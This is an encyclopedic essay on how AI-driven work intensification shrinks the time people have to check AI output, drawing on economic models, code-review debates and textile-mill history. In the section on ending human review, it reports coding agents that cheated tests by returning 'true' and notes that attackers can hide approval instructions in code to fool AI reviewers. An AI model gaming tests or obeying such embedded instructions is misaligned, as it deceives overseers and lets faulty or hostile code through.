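# Work intensification from AI assistance and the quality of human checking

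## How a faster pace can take time away from checking

Work intensification is a rise in the effort, or in the number of tasks, that people put into each hour of work. Economists and trade unions have studied it for decades in factories, schools and call centres. The subject now includes generative AI, software that produces text, computer code and analyses on request. A draft that used to take a person hours may now take minutes. AI systems still make mistakes, so someone usually has to check the output before anyone relies on it. Checking is also called "verification" or "review", and programmers mostly say "review".

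When employers or workers use the hours saved by AI to raise output targets, each item gets less time. If that leaves too little time to check an item, the result is a checking squeeze, and errors may reach patients, clients or running software. Researchers disagree about how common this is and how much harm it does.

### Who checks, and why

People check AI output mainly because they answer for it. A doctor who accepts a suggested prescription is responsible for the dose, and a lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief answers to the court for the cases it cites. Software developers are in the same position. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and set expectations through an "AI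 maturity model". Its developers had to understand the generated code well enough to remain accountable for it, and interviewees described costs that included heavier workloads and anxiety about accountability.

Office workers describe something similar. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues spoke in 2023 with 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized firms in Kenya and Nigeria. These workers usually found it harder to make a draft defensible enough to send to a client than to produce one. They had to test it against professional standards, trace sources when the AI's references failed, and decide which tasks to keep away from the software. AI tools were much weaker in 2023 than they are now, so the amount of repair has probably changed more than the reason for doing it.

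Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, describe a global survey in which 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. They also mention the consulting firm Deloitte Australia, which apologised for a A$440,000 government report containing several AI-generated errors. The survey figure does not show how often people skip checking, or whether they do so because they lack time, trust the output, or have little at stake.

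### How checking differs from making

Someone writing a memo generally knows when it is done, but a checker has no such signal. The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh, in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), points out that checkers start without knowing whether there is an error, what it would look like or where to look, so they have to decide what to examine and when to stop. Feigh compares the task to airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. When checkers find an error, the work has to be corrected and checked again. Finding nothing can feel like wasted time, which gives them little incentive to look hard.

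Checking work by other people or a machine is also harder than checking your own. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies which found that people remember what they produced themselves far better than what they only read. People tend to believe text that reads smoothly. Someone checking another person's memo has to rebuild the reasoning behind each figure, which the writer already knows. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this argument about scientific papers: the author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. A person who asks AI for a draft has to do the same when checking it.

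How long should a check take, then? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error and the average time to find it is k minutes, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

With k at 5 minutes, a five-minute check catches the error 63% of the time, a ten-minute check 86% and a twenty-minute check 98%. Each extra minute adds less than the one before, and no amount of checking makes catching the error certain. In Lijo's model, checking saves time only when q, the share of drafts with an error, is above k/(D − R), where R is the minutes a repair takes and D is the minutes lost later if the error escapes. The best checking time is k times the natural logarithm of the ratio of q to that threshold. If a repair takes ten minutes and an escaped error takes up ten hours, the threshold is about 0.85%. The worker should then check for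 about 12 minutes if one draft in ten is wrong, and for less than a minute if one in a hundred is wrong.

The model assumes that each draft has at most one serious error and that the worker knows the true error rate, and its logarithm holds only if errors are found in the assumed pattern over time. But it does define how much checking an item needs. Shorter checks are no loss when the drafts have improved enough to justify them, so a drop in checking time doesn't by itself show that a faster pace has squeezed out needed checks. Sources, tests and marked changes also help, because they make errors quicker to find.

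### Pace, effort and error

Green (2000), in *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?*, defined work intensification as an increase in "the proportion of effective labour performed for each hour of work". Technology can intensify work by closing the gaps in a working day. Green describes a Japanese factory that put lights at each workstation. A green light meant the worker had time to spare, a red light stopped the line, and an amber light, which managers preferred, meant the worker was close to full capacity. Call-centre software similarly closes gaps by delivering each call straight after the last. People often check finished work in such gaps, so closing them may reduce checking as well as rest.

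Work extension, meaning longer hours, is separate from work intensification. *Work intensity and unsustainable work* likewise treats working time and work intensity as two dimensions of effort. Everyday usage is looser, and Creagh's *Work intensification*, a report for the British union federation TUC, counts work that spills over into private life as intensification.

"Speed-up" is the older shop-floor term for work intensification. A US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1965) glossary recorded it as workers' term for conditions that force them to raise effort or production in a given time without a matching rise in earnings. The glossary also listed "stretchout", which meant having to tend more machines or take on extra duties in the same time. That describes one programmer supervising several AI agents fairly well. Speed-up now also means any rise in the pace demanded of the same people, often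 after new machinery arrives. Pay matters to the worker, but a raise doesn't restore the time lost for checking.

A throughput expectation is the amount of finished work that others expect from a person in a given period. It can be a formal quota, a stated goal or a custom. Creagh reproduces a list from a European survey of working conditions of things that set the pace of work. It includes numerical targets, but also colleagues' work, customers' demands, the speed of a machine and the direct control of a boss. An expectation can therefore rise without anyone setting a new numerical target. Alami and colleagues note that AI can overload people by raising expected throughput or simply by creating more output to inspect.

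The speed-accuracy trade-off is the tendency of people to make more errors when they decide faster. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews more than a century of research on it, going back to a 1911 experiment in which people judged which of two lines was longer. The leading explanation is that a person deciding between two answers gathers evidence bit by bit and responds once it passes a threshold. Hurrying lowers the threshold, so the answer comes sooner but rests on less evidence and is more likely to reflect chance. Most of these experiments involve choices made in a second or so. Reading a contract takes longer, so the size of the effect does not carry over directly.

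Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, even when the suggestion is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, repeats a standard division of the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both using software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Correct warnings cut errors by 58.8%, but incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no warning of a real mistake, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it.

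Automation bias and time pressure are easy to confuse because both produce quick approvals. A checker who trusts the machine too much may approve its work in two minutes even with an hour free, so a longer deadline will not help much. The two can also reinforce each other. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is ending, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

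### The time budget

Suppose a person works H hours in a period, has to finish n items, and needs m hours to make each one. Each item has H/n hours to itself. Making takes m of those hours, and the rest is the checking time per item, c:

c = H/n − m

In a hypothetical 40-hour week, a worker produces 10 items. Each item takes three hours to make and needs one hour of checking, which fills the week. AI then cuts the making time to one hour per item.

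| Situation | Items per week | Total making time | Total checking time | Checking time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 30 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| With AI | 10 | 10 hours | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| With AI | 20 | 20 hours | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| With AI | 25 | 25 hours | 15 hours | 36 minutes |
| With AI | 30 | 30 hours | 10 hours | 20 minutes |

If each item takes m hours to make and v hours to check, at most H/(m + v) items fit into H hours. With one hour of checking, the limit is 20. Although making an item is now three times as fast, output can only double before checking time runs short. If AI output needs an hour and a half of checking, because the checker did not write it, the limit drops to 16. A target of 20 then leaves each item half an hour short of the checking it needs, even though the checker spends as long on each item as before AI arrived.

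Total checking time can rise while checking time per item falls. At 25 items a week, the person checks for 15 hours, up from 10 before AI, but each item gets 36 minutes instead of an hour. The same pattern holds between 20 and 30 items. So a survey in which workers report spending more of their week on checking is not evidence that each item gets enough time.

Even if drafting were instant (m = 0), a 40-hour week would hold only 40 one-hour checks. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that human capacity to verify becomes the binding constraint on growth once AI makes execution cheap.

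*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, provides real figures to compare with the example. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. The 404 minutes are the experts' own estimates, which other reviewers validated, while software recorded the 109. GPT-5 needed only about four and a half minutes to produce its version. Lijo calculates that the review time alone limits the speedup to about 3.6 times, however good the drafts are, which means some 21 tasks in a 40-hour week instead of six. The speedup at the time was far smaller, 1.12 times, because graders preferred GPT-5's version to the expert's only 39% of the time and the calculation has the expert redo the rest from scratch. Newer models will need fewer redos. The review time is also approximate, because the graders were comparing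 pieces of work and did not have to sign them off.

The formula leaves out the time repairs take. If a quarter of drafts need an extra hour of correction and rechecking, the limit of 20 falls to 17. For people who only review what others make, m is zero. If their load doubles, as researchers have found among code reviewers, their time per item halves unless they work longer or drop other duties. The value of c is also an average, and a good checker may give five minutes to a routine item and an hour to a risky one.

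It also assumes that people check only in the time left after making the draft. This is plausible, because a missing check is less obvious than a missing draft. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI for a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One reads the draft against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. A manager who counts only briefs and minutes would take the second analyst as the standard, and a target based on that pace would leave no time for checking.

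### What the arithmetic leaves open

The formula does not require n to rise. If the employer keeps the target at 10, the checker has three hours per item with AI, and the concern no longer applies. Much therefore depends on what employers and workers do with the saved time, and whether they raise the target above 20, or above 16.

If they do, the damage depends on how long the errors take to find. Suppose finding one takes 30 minutes on average. By Lijo's search formula, a 60-minute check would catch 86% of errors, a 36-minute check 70%, and a 20-minute check 49%. If finding one takes only five minutes, a 20-minute check would still catch 98%. It takes experiments and workplace records to find out which case is closer to real checking, and whether people under pressure search as steadily as the formula assumes.

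Software might do part of the checking. A tool that cut the human share from an hour to 20 minutes per item would make 30 items a week feasible again, provided it caught what the person no longer has time to find. An employer or a regulator could also cap the number of items or reserve time for each. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, argue that organisations have to budget for human oversight, and that a nominal human in the loop is not enough. For university tutors who check AI-written study materials, *Verified, not generated* (2026) recommends counting the work in their paid workload and logging the time spent on each item, so that course teams can see a decline in checking before it affects students.

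## Four views of what AI does to checking time

People who agree that AI saves drafting time still disagree about how it affects checking. Some expect higher targets to use up the saved hours and displace checking. Others expect people to use those hours to check better. Some software engineers think people should stop checking AI output item by item. Some researchers think the technology doesn't determine the outcome, because managers, teams and regulators decide how to use it. Much of the recent argument comes from people in software, but the economics behind it is older and applies to any job with more than one task.

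### Output is counted and care is not

Some fear that AI will squeeze checking time because effort drifts towards output that employers can see. By Friday a manager can count the finished briefs or merged code changes. The errors that a careful reader would have caught are much harder to count, because many turn up months later in another department and some are never found.

Holmstrom and Milgrom gave this argument its mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention toward the tasks that are measured. A factory worker on piece rates may turn out more goods of worse quality, and a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop encouraging curiosity.

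Suppose a job consists of drafting and checking, and the employer can measure only the drafting. The worker is content to work eight hours a day and finds both tasks equally tiring. The day's work is worth $100 × √(drafting hours × checking hours) to the firm, so unchecked drafts are worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to favour either task and follows instructions. Four hours of each produce work worth $400. If the firm adds a bonus of $10 for each hour's worth of drafts, the worker drafts all day, perhaps stays late, and produces nothing of value. A bonus of $1 would have the same effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in such a case is a fixed wage with no bonus.

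Real jobs are less stark. Unchecked drafts usually have some value, and most people do some checking without extra pay. A milder version of the model allows for both. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for an extra hour of drafting is

bonus = D − x × V

where D is the value to the firm of one more hour of drafting, V is the value of one more hour of checking, and x is the checking time that each extra hour of drafting displaces. If D is $60, V is $80 and x is half an hour, the best bonus is $20. A manager who forgets about checking would offer $60. If an extra hour of checking is worth $120, the bonus should be zero.

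AI strengthens the incentive to produce more even if the employer doesn't change the pay scheme. Someone who gets a $10 bonus per brief and takes three hours to draft one earns $3.33 in bonuses per hour of drafting. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, that rises to $10 an hour, while checking still earns no bonus. A performance review that counts finished items can have the same effect without any bonus.

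Targets also change over time. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described how planners use current performance to set future targets, so that a good result today brings a harder target tomorrow. Soviet factories that met their plan, for example, got a bigger one. Private firms face the same problem when they install new equipment, as Bhaskar (2014) explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. At first neither the firm nor its workers know how much a person can do with the machine, so the firm watches output and adjusts the standard. Workers who expect this have a reason to hold back. Bhaskar cites workplace studies, the earliest from 1931, in which groups agreed on a lower pace and punished anyone who exceeded it. Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) have looked for the same effect among executives.

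AI is new equipment in this sense. In the 40-hour week described earlier, a worker with AI could finish 20 items and still check each for an hour. If everyone keeps checking in full, a firm that raises its target to match output will move from 10 items to 20 and stop there. The ratchet becomes harmful when someone checks less. Suppose one worker delivers 28 items in a busy month by cutting each check to 26 minutes. The firm sees this as a productivity gain and makes 24 the new standard, which leaves everyone 40 minutes to check each item, and the next busy month starts from that standard. Workers could protect their checking time by limiting their output, but they would have to hide what AI can do, and one eager colleague would reveal it.

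Employers lose money when errors escape, though, so they have a reason to prevent this. Holmstrom and Milgrom expected sensible employers to weaken incentives, monitor quality, or split jobs so that one person does the countable work and another does the rest. They noted that piece rates were fairly rare in manufacturing and often came with close attention to quality.

Those who expect a squeeze can reply that an employer first has to notice the loss. *Queue & AI* (2026) models work that passes through several stages and shows how faster individual tasks can slow the whole flow, because review takes time and missed errors come back as rework. Average time saved per task doesn't capture this slowdown. Delays also grow steeply near full capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, a reviewer who can handle ten items a day and receives eight returns each one after half a day on average. At nine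 items the average is a full day, and at nine and a half it is two. The reviewer's obvious way to clear such a queue is to read faster, and splitting the job stops helping once someone starts counting the reviewer's approvals.

### Saved time pays for better checking

Optimists expect AI to free reviewers for higher-level questions. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers at a large software company. Several reasoned that AI tools can clear up many of the defects and small faults that used to occupy reviewers. Reviewers can then ask whether a change solves the right problem and suits the design, which AI judges less well. One developer expected "much richer higher-level review".

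*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites a study of Microsoft from before generative AI, in which reviewers' comments were mostly style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent. If software takes over the style corrections and minor improvements, reviewers have more time for questions about intent, even if the total time for a review stays the same.

AI can also speed up the search for errors. Developers ask it to summarise a change, walk through it line by line or show how its parts depend on each other. By Lijo's search formula, if the average time to find an error falls from 30 minutes to 15, a 20-minute check catches 74% of errors instead of 49%.

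A more reliable AI also needs fewer checks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a long task as a chain of steps in which a person has to check often enough to keep the chance of no errors between checks above a set minimum. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the minimum is 80%, the person has to check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a thousand-step task. At 99.9% per step, the interval grows to 223 steps, and four checks are enough. Output would then have to grow about tenfold before the person had to do as many checks as before.

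Liang's own conclusion is more pessimistic. Under the model's assumptions, better AI lowers the human effort per unit of work, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. The two readings are compatible, because total human effort depends on whether reliability improves faster than output grows, which the model does not specify.

A bigger difficulty is that the person who saves the time is often not the person who has to check. An author finishes a change in an hour instead of a day, and a colleague receives more and larger changes to read. Newman and colleagues' interviewees also described poorly explained changes, pressure to approve quickly, and fatigue. A reviewer under these conditions may focus on design and intent only because there is no time to read the lines.

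The interviewees proposed giving the checking back to whoever saved time by using AI. Authors would read their own AI-written changes, run an AI reviewer over them and explain what they were trying to do before asking a colleague to look. Organisations would also set aside more hours for review. This is sensible, but the optimism then depends on somebody introducing and enforcing these rules.

### People should stop checking item by item

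Monperrus makes the fullest case for giving up routine human review. The argument concerns coding agents, AI systems that write, test and repair software with little human direction. Code review has four aims: finding defects, keeping to standards, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of what has changed. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all four more cheaply. While a human reviewer sees a list of changed lines, an agent can read the whole file, its tests, history and documentation, then fix the problem it finds and rerun the tests. It can do this for every change, at any hour.

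Monperrus calls the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people must approve it, a "dead end". A person reading hundreds of lines of plausible code is badly placed to spot a subtle mistake, and tends to approve because the code looks right and the tests pass. The number of reviewers also doesn't grow with output, so the queue gets longer and review becomes a formality. Those who fear that AI will squeeze checking time share these concerns, but they want to protect the reviewer's time. Monperrus thinks a hurried approval gives false assurance and that requiring it wastes the speed that AI brings.

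People would build and maintain the system that does the checking instead of checking each item themselves. Suppose a team spends 200 hours on automated checks, after which each change needs five minutes of human attention instead of an hour. The team recovers that time after about 220 changes, and the next 1,000 changes take 83 hours of human time instead of 1,000. The team can then produce much more without running out of reviewers.

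Some teams already work this way. StrongDM, which makes security software, gave its AI team the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans", as its technology chief McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. StrongDM's agents sometimes cheated on their tests by writing code that just returned "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. McCarthy's team responded with "scenarios", descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code so that the agent writing the program could not alter them. An AI judge then estimates what fraction of the runs through these scenarios would satisfy a user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

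An OpenAI team that built an internal product entirely with agents lets people review changes but doesn't require it. Lopopolo (2026) explains in *Harness engineering* that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That holds when a mistake does little harm before somebody fixes it, which is usually true of a broken office tool but not of a wrong prescription. Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output, and that the team doesn't yet know how well the design of an agent-built system holds up over years.

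A common worry about AI reviewers is that they share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Monperrus proposes requiring several reviewers, based on different models, to agree before a change goes through, and training them to flag when they are uncertain. The benefit of using several reviewers depends on how much their mistakes differ. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, only 0.8% of errors get past all three when their misses are unrelated, but 20% do when they all miss the same ones. Monperrus offers no such remedy for attackers who hide an instruction to approve the code in the code itself. No complete defence exists against this attack, which doesn't work on human reviewers.

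Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how responsibility for software is assigned, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. If nobody wrote or read the code, it is unclear who should answer for the harm it does. Monperrus would keep a named person for high-risk changes, new architecture and code that regulators oversee, while McCarthy's rule, as written, makes no such exceptions. Under Monperrus's proposal, ethical questions would be handled when people decide what to build and through monitoring once the software is in use.

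The argument is also strongest where a machine can test whether the output is right. Liang explicitly notes that tests and formal proofs can make checking time independent of the amount of output, but that someone still has to read a strategy paper or a standard report.

### Whoever sets the pace decides

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that AI can make software better or worse, depending on how a team organises review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads by practitioners, drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, and had a language model label the arguments in each. They used three versions of the model: one was neutral, one looked for ways AI might weaken review, and one looked for ways it might strengthen it. The researchers then identified by hand the causes and effects the writers described.

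The result is a causal diagram with 26 factors and 67 links. The factors at the top are effects of AI, such as more code, a polished surface, and missing explanations of why the code looks as it does. The factors at the bottom are outcomes, including speed, quality and security. A team can influence the factors in between: how deeply reviewers read, how many hours they have, how skilled and motivated they are, and which changes need human review. Most paths from top to bottom pass through the depth of reading and the reviewer's skill.

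The same coding agent can lead to quite different results depending on how a team handles review. AI increases the amount of code, which gives reviewers more to check. If their hours stay the same, they read less closely and miss more. If the team gives them more hours, they can keep reading closely for a while, but people who review all day get tired and lose interest. Requiring human approval for everything causes delay. A team can also send only risky changes to people and let automated checks handle the rest, which reduces the load without making the remaining reviews shallower.

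Similarly, a trusting reviewer checks polished code less carefully, while a suspicious one reads it more closely, takes longer and finds more. Code authors who aren't allowed to blame the AI also have more reason to check what they submit. Agarwal and colleagues assign no fixed direction to the effects of automated review on quality and security, or to the effect of review policy on delay.

Some of the links in the diagram form loops. A shallow review teaches the reviewer little about the code, so the next review is harder to do well. Spending less time programming also weakens the skills that reviewing depends on. A few months of rushed checking could therefore do harm that giving reviewers more time wouldn't immediately undo. The diagram also shows a risk in the optimists' view, since reviewers who attend only to design can lose their understanding of the code even while concentrating hard.

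Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory to test, with 17 propositions that future studies could refute. The theory rests on what people say about review, and enthusiasts and vendors write more than most. Some of the texts may also be AI-written.

A team may not be able to choose its own pace. A manager may order developers to double their output, as happened at one company Newman and colleagues mention, and that manager may be responding to competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes such a race in automation. Firms automate to win customers from one another, but because they all do it, the gains in market share cancel out. Economists call this a Red Queen effect. Checking could follow the same pattern. A firm that halves its checks can promise faster delivery, and if customers can't judge quality in advance, its rivals have to follow, which leaves all of them with more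 errors and roughly the same customers as before.

Defenders of this view can answer that competition moves the decision to a higher level. A regulator, a professional body or an industry-wide agreement can set a minimum level of checking that binds every rival. In Catalini and colleagues' model, liability and insurance rules also change how much verification is worth paying for. But if defenders can always point to another decision-maker, no outcome could count against the claim that people decide. The claim becomes testable if they specify the decision, for instance by predicting that two teams with the same tools and different review rules will miss different shares of errors.

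### When a worker stops checking

Checking can fall even if nobody raises a target. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do each task by hand or delegate it to AI, and who then decides how much effort, s, to put into checking. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task. A delegated task succeeds with probability

p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

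where p_a and p_w are the chances that the AI and the worker get the task right, and φ(s) is the share of AI errors that the check catches. That share also depends on the worker's checking reliability, α. A worker with a higher α catches more errors for the same effort. The worker weighs success against effort. The employer has more to gain from success and more to lose from failure, and bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort.

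The following table shows the choices that suit a worker of medium speed. It uses Huang and colleagues' illustrative values, in which the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. Units are arbitrary, and effort runs from 0 to 1.

| How the worker does the task | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Tasks done correctly | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
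| By hand | none needed | none | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| With AI, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| With AI, α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| With AI, α = 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Every worker in the table gains from AI, but the employer loses from the one with an α of 0.1. This worker doesn't check at all because checking would find too few errors to justify the effort, not because of laziness or bias towards the machine. For someone of this speed, checking becomes worthwhile at an α of about 0.18. At 0.2, the worker still checks only a little and catches about 6% of errors.

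The sudden jumps occur between working by hand and delegating. For example, a faster worker, whose manual effort costs 1.3 units instead of 2.5 and whose α is again 0.1, does everything by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. At 66%, the same worker delegates everything and checks nothing, so the share of tasks done correctly drops from 75% to 66% even though the AI has improved. A small difference in checking reliability can also cause a jump. If manual effort costs only one unit, a worker with an α of 0.35 does every task by hand, while one with an α of 0.36 delegates every task and checks with considerable effort, though success barely changes.

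The model gives some support to each of the four views. It supports the fear of a squeeze because a time limit reduces the benefit of checking. If the best checker in the table may spend only 0.3 units of effort on a check, the share of errors caught falls from 58% to 38%, and success returns to 75%, no better than by hand. The model also supports the optimists, because the two reliable checkers do better work with AI than without it. The case for ending routine checks when errors do little harm is stronger if the AI succeeds 95% of the time, because even a perfect check by this worker would then raise success by less than four percentage points.

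It is perhaps most informative about what employers can do. An employer can reward visible checking, and the worker with an α of 0.1 would start to check once the reward covered about 44% of the effort. But even at full effort this worker would catch only 17% of errors. More pay or more time helps little if a worker can't recognise a mistake, so training or better checking tools would have to come first. The basic model also assumes that workers know how reliable the AI is. Those who overestimate its reliability delegate more and check less.

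### Where the views part

The views differ on five questions, and the first is whether AI raises the pace of work. The squeeze view is right only if AI raises the pace by more than the saved time can cover. The optimistic view requires that the people who check keep some of that time. If the pace rises under some managers but not under others with the same tools, that supports the view that management decides how AI affects checking time.

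The next question is how far accuracy falls when people have less time to check, which depends on how long errors take to find. Monperrus's case raises the possibility that people miss subtle errors in AI-written code even with plenty of time, in which case longer reviews would help less than expected.

Workplaces that already check large volumes of AI output should show which of these effects dominates. If AI squeezes checking time, reviewers would approve work faster and miss more errors. If the optimists are right, reviewers would discuss intent and design more, with no rise in errors. If management matters most, results would differ widely between teams, depending on their staffing and review rules.

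Automated checkers may also be able to replace the lost human attention, but only if they catch the errors that hurried people miss, including those the AI that wrote the code tends to overlook.

Finally, a limit on pace, such as a cap on items per day or an hour reserved for each check, protects accuracy only if someone keeps it in force through busy months, good results and new competition. The ratchet and the Red Queen race give reasons to expect such limits to erode, so those who think management decides have to show that some limits last.

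## Speed-up after earlier waves of automation

Labour-saving machines have often raised the pace of work for the people who remain, but not everywhere and not always by demanding more effort. Cotton weaving is a useful comparison because power-loom weavers spent much of the day watching machines for faults, which resembles supervising AI. According to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), working conditions in Britain deteriorated as the power loom and the factory spread, while real wages stayed largely flat into the 1820s. American mill records show the pace of work in more detail.

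### From one loom to eight

A power loom wove by itself until something stopped it. The weaver replaced empty shuttles, mended broken threads and tried to catch faults before they ruined the cloth. Beginners might keep their looms running only 20% of the time, because they worked slowly, caused errors and noticed problems too late.

Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, compiled figures for US mills making similar coarse cloth. The last column is the product of the two before it, and the 1810 row is an estimate for a handloom.

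| Year | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1819 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1835 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7 |
| 1855 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 1879 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 1901 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37 |

Faster looms were not enough to produce this rise. Suppose a loom runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of the weaver's time. If the stops are evenly staggered, one weaver can keep ten looms going. A loom that runs twice as fast needs attention after four and a half minutes, so the weaver can keep only five or six going, and output per weaver stays the same. In Bessen's model, a fully occupied weaver can produce more only if stops become rarer or quicker to deal with.

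Some inventions reduced how much weavers had to watch their looms. The "protector" stopped the loom when the shuttle was out of place, which prevented accidents that could break hundreds of threads. The "weft fork" stopped it when the crosswise thread broke or ran out. Without a weft fork, the loom kept running, and the weaver might have to back it up by hundreds of passes of the shuttle. The Northrop automatic loom, which US mills began using in 1895, also replaced empty bobbins by itself. *Labour repression & the Indo-Japanese divergence* (Pseudoerasmus, 2017), an essay on economic history, reports figures from Bessen's later work showing that by 1900 an American weaver could handle about eight ordinary power looms or 18 automatic ones.

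In the same figures, a New England weaver with one power loom in the early 19th century spent 70–75% of the time watching it. By 1900, a weaver with eight looms spent about 20% of the time watching them. Watching time per loom therefore fell from roughly 43 minutes an hour to a minute and a half. Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, attributes much of the growth in output to better workers who needed less time to monitor their looms.

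Bessen's figures show that weavers could produce far more ordinary cloth with much less watching, but not whether a larger share of it was defective. Bessen compares cloths of a similar standard so that differences in quality don't distort the productivity figures, and does not count flaws.

### Skill and effort at Lowell

In 1842, during a depression, the mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, began giving weavers three looms instead of two. The weavers had trouble keeping up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. Even at that speed, three looms could produce about 27% more than two had before. About a year and a half later the looms were back at their original speed, and output per loom had largely recovered.

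In *AI and Productivity*, Silberzahn (2026) compares these weavers to people checking AI output and writes that the mills slowed the looms to keep quality acceptable. Bessen (2008) gives only one reason for the slowdown, which is that the weavers had difficulty keeping up. The case is therefore good evidence that one person can supervise only a limited number of machines, but weaker evidence that adding a machine lets more flaws through.

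Bessen uses the weavers' pay to test whether they worked harder or learned to do the job better. The Lawrence Company in Lowell paid by the piece and left the rate unchanged for the first months with three looms. It then cut the rate twice, to 28% below its old level by January 1843. If extra effort explained the gains, output should have been highest in June and July 1842, when each piece still earned the full rate. Instead, output showed no clear trend until it rose in early 1844. It also didn't fall after the pay cuts, as it might have if the weavers had been deliberately holding back. New weavers with three or four looms took longer to reach full speed than those who had started on two, which fits the idea that the extra looms required new skills.

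Output per weaver-hour in the company's weaving room grew by 2.9% a year between 1835 and 1855. Bessen attributes 2.5 percentage points of this to learning, at most 0.3 to inventions and other changes, and 0.1 to replacing labour with machines as wages rose. Inventions contributed more over the whole century, accounting for 1.5 to 2.1 points of the 3.2% annual growth, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 for learning. The learning figure for 1835–55 is what remains after subtracting the other causes, so it would also include any extra effort that the pay test did not detect.

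In an essay, Pseudoerasmus puts more weight on effort and interprets Bessen's 2012 estimates to mean that the rise in looms per weaver accounts for about a quarter of the century's productivity growth and more than 60% of the growth after 1819. Pseudoerasmus attributes that share to harder work. The economic historian Gregory Clark similarly argued that weavers in countries with more looms per person worked more intensely.

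Both explanations can be partly right. Skilled weavers anticipated stoppages and coordinated their looms better, so they needed less time to watch each one. The mills then assigned them more looms, until active tasks took up about 80% of a weaver's day. This counts as work intensification even if practice made each task easier. It did not necessarily leave too little time for checking, because a skilled weaver could safely look at each loom less often.

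Weavers took time to learn to tend a third loom, and the mills lost output equal to about 15% of a year's production per loom while they learned. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, finds that adding the third loom would have been unprofitable before 1842. Most weavers had been farm girls who stayed only for a while, and local workers who stayed longer gave the mills more time to recover the lost output. An employer who doubles a reviewer's load and expects full output immediately ignores the kind of learning period that the weavers needed.

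### The stretch-out and the limits workers set

In the 1920s and 1930s, textile workers in the American South openly resisted the stretch-out, the practice of assigning more machines to each worker. Pseudoerasmus recounts that workers without a union staged hundreds of spontaneous walkouts over it between 1929 and 1931. The stretch-out was also a central grievance in the national textile strike of 1934.

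The number of looms each weaver ran varied widely, even between mills with similar machines. Around 1910 a weaver ran about eight power looms in New England, 1.5 in China, and fewer than two in India and Japan. By the early 1930s Japanese weavers ran six each, while the Indian average was still about two. Better machines explain little of the gap. Even where Indian mills installed automatic looms, workers accepted only four to six each, while Japanese weavers ran 20 to 25.

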